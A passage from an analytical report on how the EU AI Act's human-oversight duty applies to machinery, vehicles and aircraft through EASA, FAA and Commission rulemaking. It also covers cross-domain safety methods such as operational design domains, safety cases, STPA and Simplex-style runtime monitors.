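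Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of this tendency, not that they resist it. A manufacturer could argue that a warning in the manual is enough to comply, but a warning is weak protection against the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* similarly concludes that the clause addresses over-reliance but cannot prevent it.

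The duty to make the output interpretable suits a system that gives advice, such as one that suggests an altitude to a pilot. It suits a robot arm's controller less well, because the controller's output is movement, which a worker beside the arm has no time to interpret.

Overseers must also be able, "in any particular situation", to disregard, override or reverse an AI system's output. A pilot can disregard a suggested altitude, but nobody can reverse a blow from a robot's gripper. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with a recent proposal for the UN vehicle rules to let a car take back control from someone who is driving unsafely.

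The last ability is to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. This wording suits a fixed robot arm well, but not an airliner in flight, which cannot halt safely.

Lawmakers required all these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so no inspector would demand that an airliner stop in mid-air. But the same phrase makes Article 14 hard to break, because the article sets no numerical requirements of its own.

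Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority to act. In a factory, the deployer would usually be the employer. Without this requirement, a manufacturer could supply an excellent stop function and the factory could assign it to someone who had never used it.

### Two routes into a product

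How the Act applies to a product depends on which section of its Annex I lists the relevant product law. Article 14 applies directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A, which include toys, lifts and medical devices. For products under Section B, lawmakers must write the requirements into each sector's own law. Only a few provisions of the Act apply directly to these products, mainly those that classify the AI, allow real-world testing and amend the sector laws.

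Road vehicles and civil aircraft have been in Section B from the start, because public authorities already approve each type against detailed technical rules. Applying the AI Act to them directly would have given manufacturers a second set of requirements and possibly a second authority to satisfy. In aviation, the stated aim was to respect the sector's technical features "without interfering with existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement mechanisms". International agreements are probably another reason, since the EU recognises other countries' approvals under the UN vehicle regulations and an extra European test for AI would complicate that.

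Section A products mostly follow a different system, in which manufacturers declare that a product meets broad legal requirements and often rely on published standards to show it. Some products also need an assessment by an independent body. Machinery is regulated this way too, which made it suitable for direct application, and the 2024 Act put it in Section A.

### How machinery changed routes

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Article 14, on human oversight, therefore does not apply directly to AI safety components in machinery, cars or aircraft, although the strength of the remaining duty differs by sector.

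| | Machinery | Road vehicles | Civil aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route in the 2024 Act | Direct | Through sector law | Through sector law |
| Route since 27 July 2026 | Through sector law | Through sector law | Through sector law |
| What rule-makers must do with Article 14 | Ensure that machinery law reflects it | Take it into account in new rules | Take it into account in new rules |
| Deadline in the Act or the Omnibus | 2 August 2028 | None | None |

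For machinery, the European Commission has to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the 2023 Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers given by the legislature. These rules must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this by another two. The Commission would have to adopt the rules by about the start of April 2028 to allow for the full four months.

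High-risk rules will start to apply to products still on the direct route on the same date as this deadline. The Omnibus postponed that date from August 2027 to August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until standards on AI exist under machinery law, a manufacturer can follow standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that its AI meets the new machinery requirements.

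Industry argued for the move on the grounds that companies should not have to apply two laws to the same robot. Manufacturers already have to assess a machine's risks, document its design and show that it meets machinery law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) described the aim as ending the need to apply both laws while keeping equivalent protection. Eurogip, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

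The best reply is that lawmakers had a less drastic remedy for duplication. The Act already let companies include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. The Omnibus also created a way to switch off individual requirements where a Section A law gives equivalent protection, and required the Commission to specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Lawmakers could have kept machinery on the direct route and used that option. However, companies would have had to wait to learn which duties still applied, and would have faced two laws even then.

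The worry for workers and their trade unions is a gap in protection. If the Commission misses its deadline, Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery in the meantime, because machinery has already left Section A. The strongest answer to this worry is that machinery law still applies. Manufacturers must still protect people from moving parts and foreseeable misuse, and the Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. Taylor Wessing advises manufacturers to assess risks using current technical standards even before harmonised ones exist.

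That answer works less well for Article 26, which requires employers to choose competent overseers and give them authority. The new machinery rules have to reflect the requirements for AI systems, including Article 14, and the provider's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, but they don't have to reflect this employer duty. General workplace safety law requires employers to train workers, but that doesn't necessarily give a trained worker the authority to stop an AI system and keep it stopped. Machinery law is also a poor place to add the duty, because it mainly regulates those who make and sell machines.

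The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety function" to exclude AI intended solely for convenience or better performance, though such AI is still a safety component if its failure would endanger people. If a learned model plans a robot arm's movements and a conventional light curtain stops the arm when anyone comes near, the manufacturer could argue that the model's failures endanger nobody and that the model needs no human oversight under these rules. This argument is reasonable if the light curtain covers every hazard, but a light curtain wouldn't stop the arm from throwing a part at someone outside it.

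A machine with an unusable stop button already breaks safety law. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* therefore goes too far for machinery when it argues that, until the high-risk rules apply, contracts will determine whether a human can actually take over, if anything does. The claim is more accurate for slower duties, such as checking that a supervisor understands a learned model's limits.

### How EASA turned one article into aviation rules

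Aviation has gone furthest along the indirect route. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, has four parts. The agency first proposes a framework that answers the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, then writes generic guidance on how to comply. Next, it adapts the rules for the areas of aviation named in the Act, and finally those for other areas such as aerodromes. The plan lists 17 existing or future sets of rules that may need changes, from aircraft design to ground handling.

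The first result was NPA 2025-07, a proposal that EASA published on 10 November 2025 and opened for comment until 10 February 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as calling it a horizontal framework for all aviation sectors. Lawyers also call the AI Act "horizontal", so EASA has in effect proposed a general AI law for aviation alone.

The table compares Article 14 with the proposal. Its description of the proposal comes from EASA and from 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone website. The table also draws on EASA's 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific aviation authorities and on *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, who represents the agency in Southeast Asia.

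| Article 14 | EASA's version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Covers all high-risk AI systems | Covers assistance (Level 1) and teamwork under human oversight (Level 2) | Narrowed |
| People can oversee the system effectively | The human role is workable in normal and abnormal operations | Added: a test of whether the role is realistic |
| Measures fit the risk, autonomy and context | AI level, five hazard classes and graded assurance levels | Made specific |
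| Overseers understand and monitor the system | Person and AI share an awareness of the situation; the organisation monitors performance | Added: duties for the AI's design and for the organisation |
| Overseers stay aware of over-reliance | A matter of human factors, with de-skilling as a related concern | Kept and extended |
| Overseers interpret the output | The system explains its output to the user during operation | Made specific |
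| Overseers can override the output | The user can override the AI | Kept |
| Overseers can stop the system in a safe state | Alerting, override and recovery | Replaced |
| Two people confirm certain biometric identifications | No counterpart | Dropped as irrelevant |

The most useful change is that EASA treats recovery, as well as stopping the system, as part of the human role. This suits aircraft, which have to keep flying after someone switches off their automation. An air traffic controller who rejects an AI's plan also needs to know where the aircraft are well enough to take over. A rule that covered only the stop button would omit this recovery, which is the hardest part of the controller's job.

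EASA's definition of explainability also covers timing. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes it as requiring that information reach people with "the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". A complete account of a neural network's calculations would be useless to a pilot 20 seconds before landing. Article 14 concerns whether people can interpret the output correctly, which a manufacturer could easily assess in an office with plenty of time.

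Article 14 does not mention de-skilling, the risk that overseers lose the skills they need to take over, which was Bainbridge's main concern. Waller's slides list it, along with gaps in competence, among the issues an applicant has to assess. The slides also move over-reliance from ethics to human factors, where EASA's specialists already deal with alarms, workload and cockpit design. This is probably an improvement, because over-reliance depends more on these details than on moral intentions.

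To make requirements proportionate, the proposal combines the severity of a hazard with its likelihood. According to 120magl, the five hazard classes range from deaths to no effect, and "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion operating hours. That figure comes from existing aviation practice, and applicants can use it in calculations, whereas the phrase "commensurate with the risks" in Article 14 includes no figure.

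EASA achieved this detail by narrowing the scope of its framework. According to 120magl, the exclusions include systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in operation. EASA told Halldale that it had deliberately limited how critical an AI system may be at first. Article 14 gives priority to the risks that remain despite other safeguards, but EASA leaves out some of the systems where those risks are greatest. This gap is smaller than it appears, because an aircraft maker still needs permission to use an excluded system under ordinary aviation rules, which are hard for a learned system to satisfy.

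Pilots' organisations object that even the narrower scope gives AI too much authority. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that humans should remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that might grant AI even limited operational authority. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a joint position paper from European and international pilots' groups, calls for humans to keep full control and accountability in all operations. EASA's Level 2 conflicts with this because it allows the AI to act before anyone approves each action. But conventional automation already does so in many cockpits, and an absolute rule would be hard to justify for minor functions. The pilots' objection is stronger where a crew can formally override the AI but would have no time to do so.

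Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned to issue its second proposal, containing the rules for each branch of aviation, in 2026. The list of recent work that EASA gave Asia-Pacific authorities for a September conference includes the first proposal but not the second. Until the second exists, nobody can check how the human role will differ between a cockpit, a control tower and a drone operator's office. The Omnibus also added the duty to take the AI Act into account to seven more articles of the EU's basic aviation law, covering areas such as air operations and aerodromes. This gives a firmer legal basis to the work EASA had planned for "other affected" areas.

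### Oversight from a distance, or by another machine

Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's AI concept paper, a draft from June 2026, gives guidance on Level 3 systems, which operate with a remote human or no human. Comments closed on 12 August. The paper is not binding, but it is EASA's most direct attempt so far to apply Article 14 to aircraft that nobody watches continuously.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog, describes two new forms of oversight in the paper. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful human. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14, according to the blog.

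Remote oversight could plausibly satisfy Article 14, which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads as requiring that a human can override the system, but not that the human be present. But a remote supervisor depends on the system's alerts, and a system that misses a danger may not send one. Uber's car in Tempe, for example, never identified the pedestrian it was about to hit. Time is also short once an alert arrives. If a delivery drone flies at 20 m/s and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to understand the problem, the drone travels 600 metres in that time.

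Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with Article 14, which requires oversight by "natural persons", because an oversight system is not a natural person. EASA could reply that people design the system, set its limits and are accountable for it, which Calvert would call distal control. But if that is enough, almost any automatic safety device counts as human oversight, and Article 14 no longer guarantees that a human can do anything while the aircraft is flying.

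A separate overseer is sound engineering, similar to the separate safety system at a chemical plant. The overseer must not share the main system's faults, and it needs a safe action to take. A drone might land in a field that someone has checked in advance, but an airliner has far fewer options.

The indirect route gives EASA room to try delegating oversight to software, because aviation rule-makers only have to take Article 14 into account. A company on the direct route, such as a lift manufacturer, has to comply with it and would find it much harder to defend replacing human overseers with software. Machinery makers could end up in between, because their new rules must "reflect" Article 14 and give consistent protection. If the Commission accepts delegated oversight for aircraft, robot makers will probably ask for it too.

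The concept paper also proposes credit for a "net safety benefit", mefby reports. If an applicant shows that its AI makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required assurance by one level, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This could help a collision-avoidance aid that prevents far more accidents than it causes. Optimistic estimates of the benefit could also be used to justify weaker checks, and preventing that depends largely on the EASA board that is to judge the estimates.

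Aircraft of this kind may be years away from approval. A training manager quoted by Halldale said EASA expected no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and none at 3B until 2050. But AI has advanced so quickly that developers may apply much sooner.

### The American comparison

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications and existing aviation rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, contrast this with EASA's practice of writing general guidance first. The FAA uses "issue papers" to agree with an applicant on what evidence a new technology needs, and expects broader standards to follow.

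In one early case, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose a low-criticality function (DAL D), and the pilot decided whether to follow each recommendation. Collins described the network, its training data, its intended conditions of use and its test results. The FAA then approved a way to show compliance, and did not lower the required assurance on account of the machine learning. The paper describing this case has three authors, one of whom works for Collins, but the facts of the case don't depend on his judgement.

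For their first approvals, EASA and the FAA both want models that stop learning before they enter service, and both are starting with less critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing before EASA's proposal, report that EASA would initially accept no machine-learning components at DAL A or B. The FAA also expects people to be able to understand or oversee an AI's decisions.

The FAA and EASA disagree more about evidence. The FAA worries that a planned joint industry standard focuses on how developers work and requires too little measurement of the finished model, such as how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. EASA's main concern was whether the standard would be ready in time for its rules under the AI Act. Until the agencies agree, a company that wants to sell in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence.

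### What the general law contributed

Article 14 seems to have added little to the technical content of aviation's rules. The FAA arrived at many of the same precautions without it, and EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, before the EU adopted the Act in 2024. EASA's ideas about assurance and human factors came mainly from aviation.

The Act gave EASA a legal reason to turn guidance into rules and a list of subjects the rules had to address. EASA presents its first proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A regulator working only from past accidents might have covered technical failures well but written less about bias or personal data. The common list also makes omissions easier to find. For example, readers can ask why EASA's human role includes recovery when Article 14 goes no further than halting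 the system, or why the instructions for machinery leave out the employer's duties.

So far, the general law mainly sets a deadline for machinery. The Commission still has to write the requirements, so nobody can judge their content yet. ISO 10218 already sets detailed limits on speed, distance and force for robots, so the new rules will be most useful if they cover what those limits leave out, such as who must understand a learned model and what that person must be able to do.

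The Act's influence is hardest to see in the rules for road vehicles. The new UN rules set their own conditions for handing control to a person, and countries without an AI Act helped write them. When the EU next revises its rules for driverless vehicles, it will have to take Article 14 into account, but it will not have to choose a particular response time or supervisor. Article 14 raises the same questions in all three domains, but the answers become enforceable only when regulators of machinery, vehicles or aircraft write them into their own rules.

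## Which safety methods have moved between domains, and what had to change?

Regulators who write their own version of a general duty such as Article 14 can still borrow one another's engineering methods. Methods should move between domains more easily than requirements, because a requirement fixes a result, such as a stopping distance, while a method is a series of steps that engineers can follow before anyone knows the result. Four methods have already moved between domains: the operational design domain, the safety case, a form of hazard analysis called STPA, and monitors that switch control from a complex controller to a simple one.

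### Listing the conditions: from roads to aircraft and farm fields

The operational design domain (ODD) began with cars. Engineers list the conditions in which an automated car should work, set limits for each, test the car within those limits and give it a way to detect when it is about to leave them. Under ISO 34503, which Brettin and colleagues summarise, the conditions fall into three groups: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements.

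The car industry defines a system's operational design domain as the conditions in which it is designed to work. EASA extended this definition to any AI-based system and to the machine-learning parts inside it, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026). Aircraft designers already had flight envelopes, which limit variables such as speed and altitude, but a flight envelope does not show whether a neural network can recognise a runway in low sun.

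The lists differ greatly. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) studies VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a hypothetical driverless tractor that loosens the soil after a harvest.

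| Condition | Automated car | VerticalCAS | Driverless tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Road types and infrastructure | Not listed | German fields with slopes of up to 10% |
| Weather and light | Rain, fog, darkness | Not listed | No rain, snow or frozen soil |
| Others nearby | Vehicles and pedestrians | One aircraft within 1,500 feet vertically and up to 60 seconds away | People under 2 metres tall |
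| The machine itself | Its speed | Its vertical speed and its previous advice | One tractor model with one implement |
| Changes the machine makes | None | None | Stubble becomes cultivated soil |

In aviation, EASA expects more than a list of the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). It also expects evidence that tests cover the whole ODD, but it has not specified how to show this. If engineers divide the height difference between two aircraft into 100 bands, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, they get more than 6 million combinations to cover.

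Stefani and colleagues first remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. For example, two aircraft moving vertically towards each other, each at 3,200 feet a minute, close about 530 feet in five seconds, so they cannot collide if they are 1,500 feet apart with five seconds to go. Removing such cases cut the space of combinations by about 60%. Engineers then check that every remaining combination has at least one test, and write tests for those that have none. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that covering every combination is necessary but does not guarantee correct behaviour, since a system can pass one test in a combination and fail another.

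Felske and colleagues added a "process" category because farm machinery differs from cars in three ways: it has unusual shapes and can be more than 48 metres wide, it usually moves at no more than 20 km/h, and it changes its surroundings as it works. The new category covers changes such as crop height dropping from 70 cm to 20 cm when a cutter bar passes.

Their tractor was first meant to work on any field in Europe. They then imagined specific situations, such as a cow at dusk on an Alpine slope, and narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) whenever the tractor might not cope. They excluded people 2 metres tall or more because the imagined software might mistake them for trees. But this limit would not keep tall people out of the field, and software that mistakes a person for a tree cannot detect that it has left its ODD. The farmer would need a fence or another kind of sensor.

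For ships, Lloyd's Register's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* recommends extending the operational design domain (ODD) into an "operational envelope" that includes the state of the ship's systems and the division of tasks between crew and automation. A 2023 paper, *Comprehensive multi-environment operational design domain taxonomy for intelligent systems safety design*, instead proposes one general list for land, air, sea and space, though the work started with only land and air. The proposal came out of a drone project for which no suitable ODD could be found.

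Christensen and colleagues avoid writing the list by hand. Their method starts from recorded conditions that engineers accept as part of the ODD. Each record gives similar conditions a score between 0 and 1, and the scores combine as

α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…

If two records give a new condition scores of 0.5 and 0.4, its combined score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7, and the condition is inside the operational design domain (ODD) if that score exceeds a chosen threshold. This method is useful when conditions depend on one another in ways that experts cannot easily describe, as weather and landing speed do. It does not show that the system is safe in the conditions inside the ODD, so engineers still have to choose the records carefully and test the system.

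### Safety cases: from oil platforms to driverless cars

To build a safety case, a company starts with a claim, such as "this taxi is acceptably safe in central Phoenix". It splits the claim into smaller ones, such as claims about detecting pedestrians and coping with brake failure, until it can support each with evidence. It also has to state its assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them.

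British nuclear operators were early users of safety cases. The method spread to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, instead of mainly complying with detailed rules. Railways also adopted the method.

UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020, applies the safety case to autonomous vehicles. The standard requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and it lists many topics that the case must address. It does not prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for driving performance. Much of what it added concerns things an oil platform's operator could take for granted, such as trained people on site and software that did not rely on machine learning. Once vehicles are in service, companies must also track indicators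 that could show an assumption in the safety case to be wrong. The new UN rules for automated driving also require a safety case.

The argument depends so much on its setting that companies struggle to reuse even parts of it. ISO 26262 allows suppliers to analyse a component before they know which car it will go into. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) reports that this is difficult in practice, and gives the example of a flat electric motor. A carmaker might fit one to each wheel or a single one to the rear axle. A motor that cuts out on one wheel could pull the car sideways, while the same fault on the axle would affect both rear wheels equally. The supplier has to analyse every arrangement, which can be harder than analysing one real car.

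A safety case can also be wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was already safe. Driverless-car companies could make the same assumption when they write their own safety cases.

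### STPA: looking for unsafe commands

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly trace what happens when a part breaks. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every part may work as specified but the system as a whole is unsafe. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
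2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. It can include software, operators, managers and regulators.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might not take effect.

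Here is the third step for the command "apply the wheel brakes":

| Question | Robotaxi | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe to withhold it? | With a pedestrian ahead | After touchdown on a short runway |
| Unsafe to give it? | Hard, with a lorry close behind | Before the wheels touch the ground |
| Unsafe timing? | After the pedestrian is too close | Too far along the runway |
| Unsafe duration? | Released while a passenger is getting out | Released before the aircraft is slow enough to turn off |

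The same questions apply to both machines because "command" and "feedback" do not refer to a particular technology. Analysts have to redraw the control structure for each machine, and they need people who know the domain to recognise which answers matter. Someone who had never worked with aircraft might not think of braking before touchdown.

STPA does not produce probabilities, so an aircraft maker still needs other methods to show that it meets the target for catastrophic failures. After identifying an unsafe MCAS command, analysts could have exposed Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would correct it by asking, in the fourth step, what the pilots would see and hear. But STPA would not have required Boeing to test the answer.

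### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can use a controller they do not fully trust if a simpler one can take over in time. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. Sha later cited the Boeing 777 as an example, since it had a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

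The complex controller proposes a command, and a monitor predicts where that command would take the machine. If the simple controller could still recover from there, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. The monitor therefore has to act before the danger is unavoidable. For a machine approaching an obstacle at speed v, with a reaction delay t and a deceleration a, the latest safe distance is

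d = vt + v²/2a.

A car travelling at 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², needs 44 metres to stop. The same formula gives a rough limit for a descending aircraft. At a vertical speed of 50 m/s, with the same delay and an upward acceleration of 20 m/s², the aircraft needs about 73 metres of height to stop descending.

The calculation is similar, but the simple controllers differ because the machines have different safe states. The controller for a fixed robot arm can be little more than a circuit that cuts the power, while an aircraft's controller needs working sensors and control surfaces to keep the aircraft flying.

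Machine learning makes the monitor harder to build. A conventional monitor can compare a measured distance with a limit, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a neural network has found the runway in a camera image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor for this task:

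- ODD monitors check stated conditions, such as visibility or the aircraft's position.
- Out-of-distribution monitors look for images unlike those used in training.
- Out-of-model-scope monitors look for signs that this particular network is likely to be wrong.

Engineers may need all three monitors, because a network can fail on a familiar-looking image and succeed on a strange one. But some of these monitors also learn from data. If the part that decides when to switch to a simple, trusted backup is also hard to verify, the backup loses much of its benefit.

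According to Aniculaesei (2026), in *Regulatory Frameworks and Development Standards for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires engineers to develop a monitor to at least the same assurance level as the function it supervises. They must also show that a common cause cannot disable both.

There is some evidence that automatic takeover saves lives. Many US Air Force F-16 fighters have a system that predicts a crash into the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up if the pilot does not. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. This is stronger evidence than companies adopting a method, although the system takes over from a human pilot rather than a neural network.

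### Warwick's framework for land, air and sea

WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, tried to combine several of these methods into one process for automated transport. An earlier cross-sector EU project, EXCROSS, which ended in 2014, screened about 300 safety projects in road, rail, sea and air transport and analysed 80 in more depth. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* compares the sectors' standards to a "Babel Tower". It also found that regulation lagged behind research, with no EU or international body to certify products across transport sectors.

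WMG began with a meeting of about 100 people in March 2022, then set up working parties on safety assurance, simulation and the public's perception of safety. They held 10 meetings, at first mostly with regulators and later also with developers and potential users. More than 30 organisations took part, including Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, Lloyd's Register and the self-driving company Wayve.

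WMG's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (March 2023) recommends a common framework based on the operational design domain (ODD), a procedure for approving simulators, standard definitions, and coordination between government programmes. It also recommends shared principles for explaining safety to the public, with independent organisations taking a leading part.

Under the framework, developers create test scenarios from accident records, STPA and other sources, and store them in a shared format. They run the scenarios in simulators and on real routes, and use the results in a safety argument. To check a simulator, they send a real vehicle and a virtual one along the same route and compare their raw sensor output. Auditors then examine the company's processes and its staff's skills, because no test programme can cover every situation.

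WMG also divides the safety case into a system safety case, which is the argument that the machine is safe within its ODD, and an operational safety case, which is the argument that it is safe in a particular place. The system case stays valid until someone modifies the machine. A company that moved a driverless shuttle from Leeds to Phoenix could keep the system case but would need a new operational one. This is a sensible way to reuse evidence, as long as the original ODD includes conditions such as desert heat.

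The working parties recorded what the domains could share and what would have to differ:

| Could be shared | Would differ |
|---|---|
| The idea of an ODD and its broad categories | The detailed conditions |
| A procedure for turning traffic rules into machine-readable form | The rules of the road, air and sea |
| A method for defining "safe enough" | The safety thresholds |
| A procedure for approving simulators | How closely a simulator must match reality |
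| Principles for remote operation | The standard for each kind of transport |

The shared column contains procedures, while most of what an inspector would need to reject a machine is in the domain-specific column. The list is based on discussions rather than trials. No manufacturer of industrial robots or large airliners contributed, so the framework has not had to cover robot arms working beside workers or aviation's strictest targets.

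WMG's second report under the same title describes the uptake up to September 2024. The clearest example is BSI's *Operational design domain taxonomy for a future flight aircraft system* (2024), a British specification that builds on an earlier one for cars but applies only to UK airspace. Maritime organisations discussed ODDs at workshops in Tokyo and Singapore. WMG also lists Britain's Automated Vehicles Act among the achievements of the period, but that law followed a review that began in 2018, well before the framework existed.

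In March 2025 BSI released a second version of the aviation specification, *Future flight systems. Operational design domain taxonomy. Specification*. Lloyd's Register wrote its report on ships in consultation with WMG. According to University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025), WMG and Wayve announced an ODD-based framework in October 2025 for testing the datasets used in self-driving cars, and a WMG professor presented it to a UN body. WMG and its partners produced much of this work, so it is weak evidence of independent demand. WMG's 2024 report contains no figures on accidents or near misses, so it is evidence of adoption but not of improved safety.

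### What York's guidance fixes and leaves open

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the safety argument and divides the work into eight stages. Developers describe where the system will operate, look for hazardous scenarios, define safe operation, derive requirements, check the design, manage failures, plan for operation outside the intended conditions, and verify the result. At the end of each stage, they fill in a template that forms one part of the safety case.

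SACE uses the same steps in every domain but requires a detailed description of the setting. If an office robot navigates by laser, for example, the developer has to list the doors around it and state what they are made of, because a laser may not detect a translucent one. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, the developer should list children separately from adults.

AMLAS, York's companion guidance, covers machine-learning components. Developers turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, then build an argument about its data, training, testing and installation. For a pedestrian detector, they would have to justify the choice of images and show that the detector met its target. AMLAS sets these steps, but the target comes from the analysis of the whole vehicle.

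SACE likewise assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues explain that the definition depends on the domain, legal factors, ethics and how people perceive risk. They also assume that the developer has a conventional safety process. SACE does not cover safety management after launch or groups of cooperating machines, so a company could follow it for one robotaxi without considering what happens when ten of them stop in the same street.

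General safety-case templates may need versions for particular industries. The University of York and DNV, a company that certifies ships, have begun a four-year project to develop and test versions for AI navigation at sea, according to DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy*.

### Borrowing for cars and drones

In *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems*, Ballingall, Sarvi and Sweatman (2022) reviewed aviation, shipping, rail, medical devices, nuclear power and autonomous weapons for lessons about automated cars. They recommend learning from these fields but warn that not every finding will suit roads.

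They also found that existing standards lacked specific guidance on whether a machine-learning system may change its own safety-critical behaviour within preset limits while in service, or only offline under human supervision. Road regulators could not copy a solution because the other domains did not have one either.

European regulators approve many drone flights through a procedure called SORA, which assesses the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft. Aniculaesei explains that SORA sets objectives but does not specify how developers should build and check the software. For example, an objective on designing for safety and reliability is optional at the two lowest of SORA's six assurance levels and must be met with high robustness at the two highest, but developers still have to work out what that means for a flight controller.

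Aniculaesei proposes a development process for drones that takes step-by-step verification from aviation and context-based hazard analysis from the car industry. Engineers would translate the conditions of a flight approval into requirements for the drone and its software, then keep a record linking each requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it. If an approval required a drone to stay inside a set area, they could trace that condition to the software that monitors its position.

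Aniculaesei does not equate SORA's levels with the grades for cars or aircraft software. SORA's levels describe how much confidence an operation needs, so the same drone might need a different level over a town than over an empty field. The process is still a proposal, and she leaves its use in a real drone project to future work.
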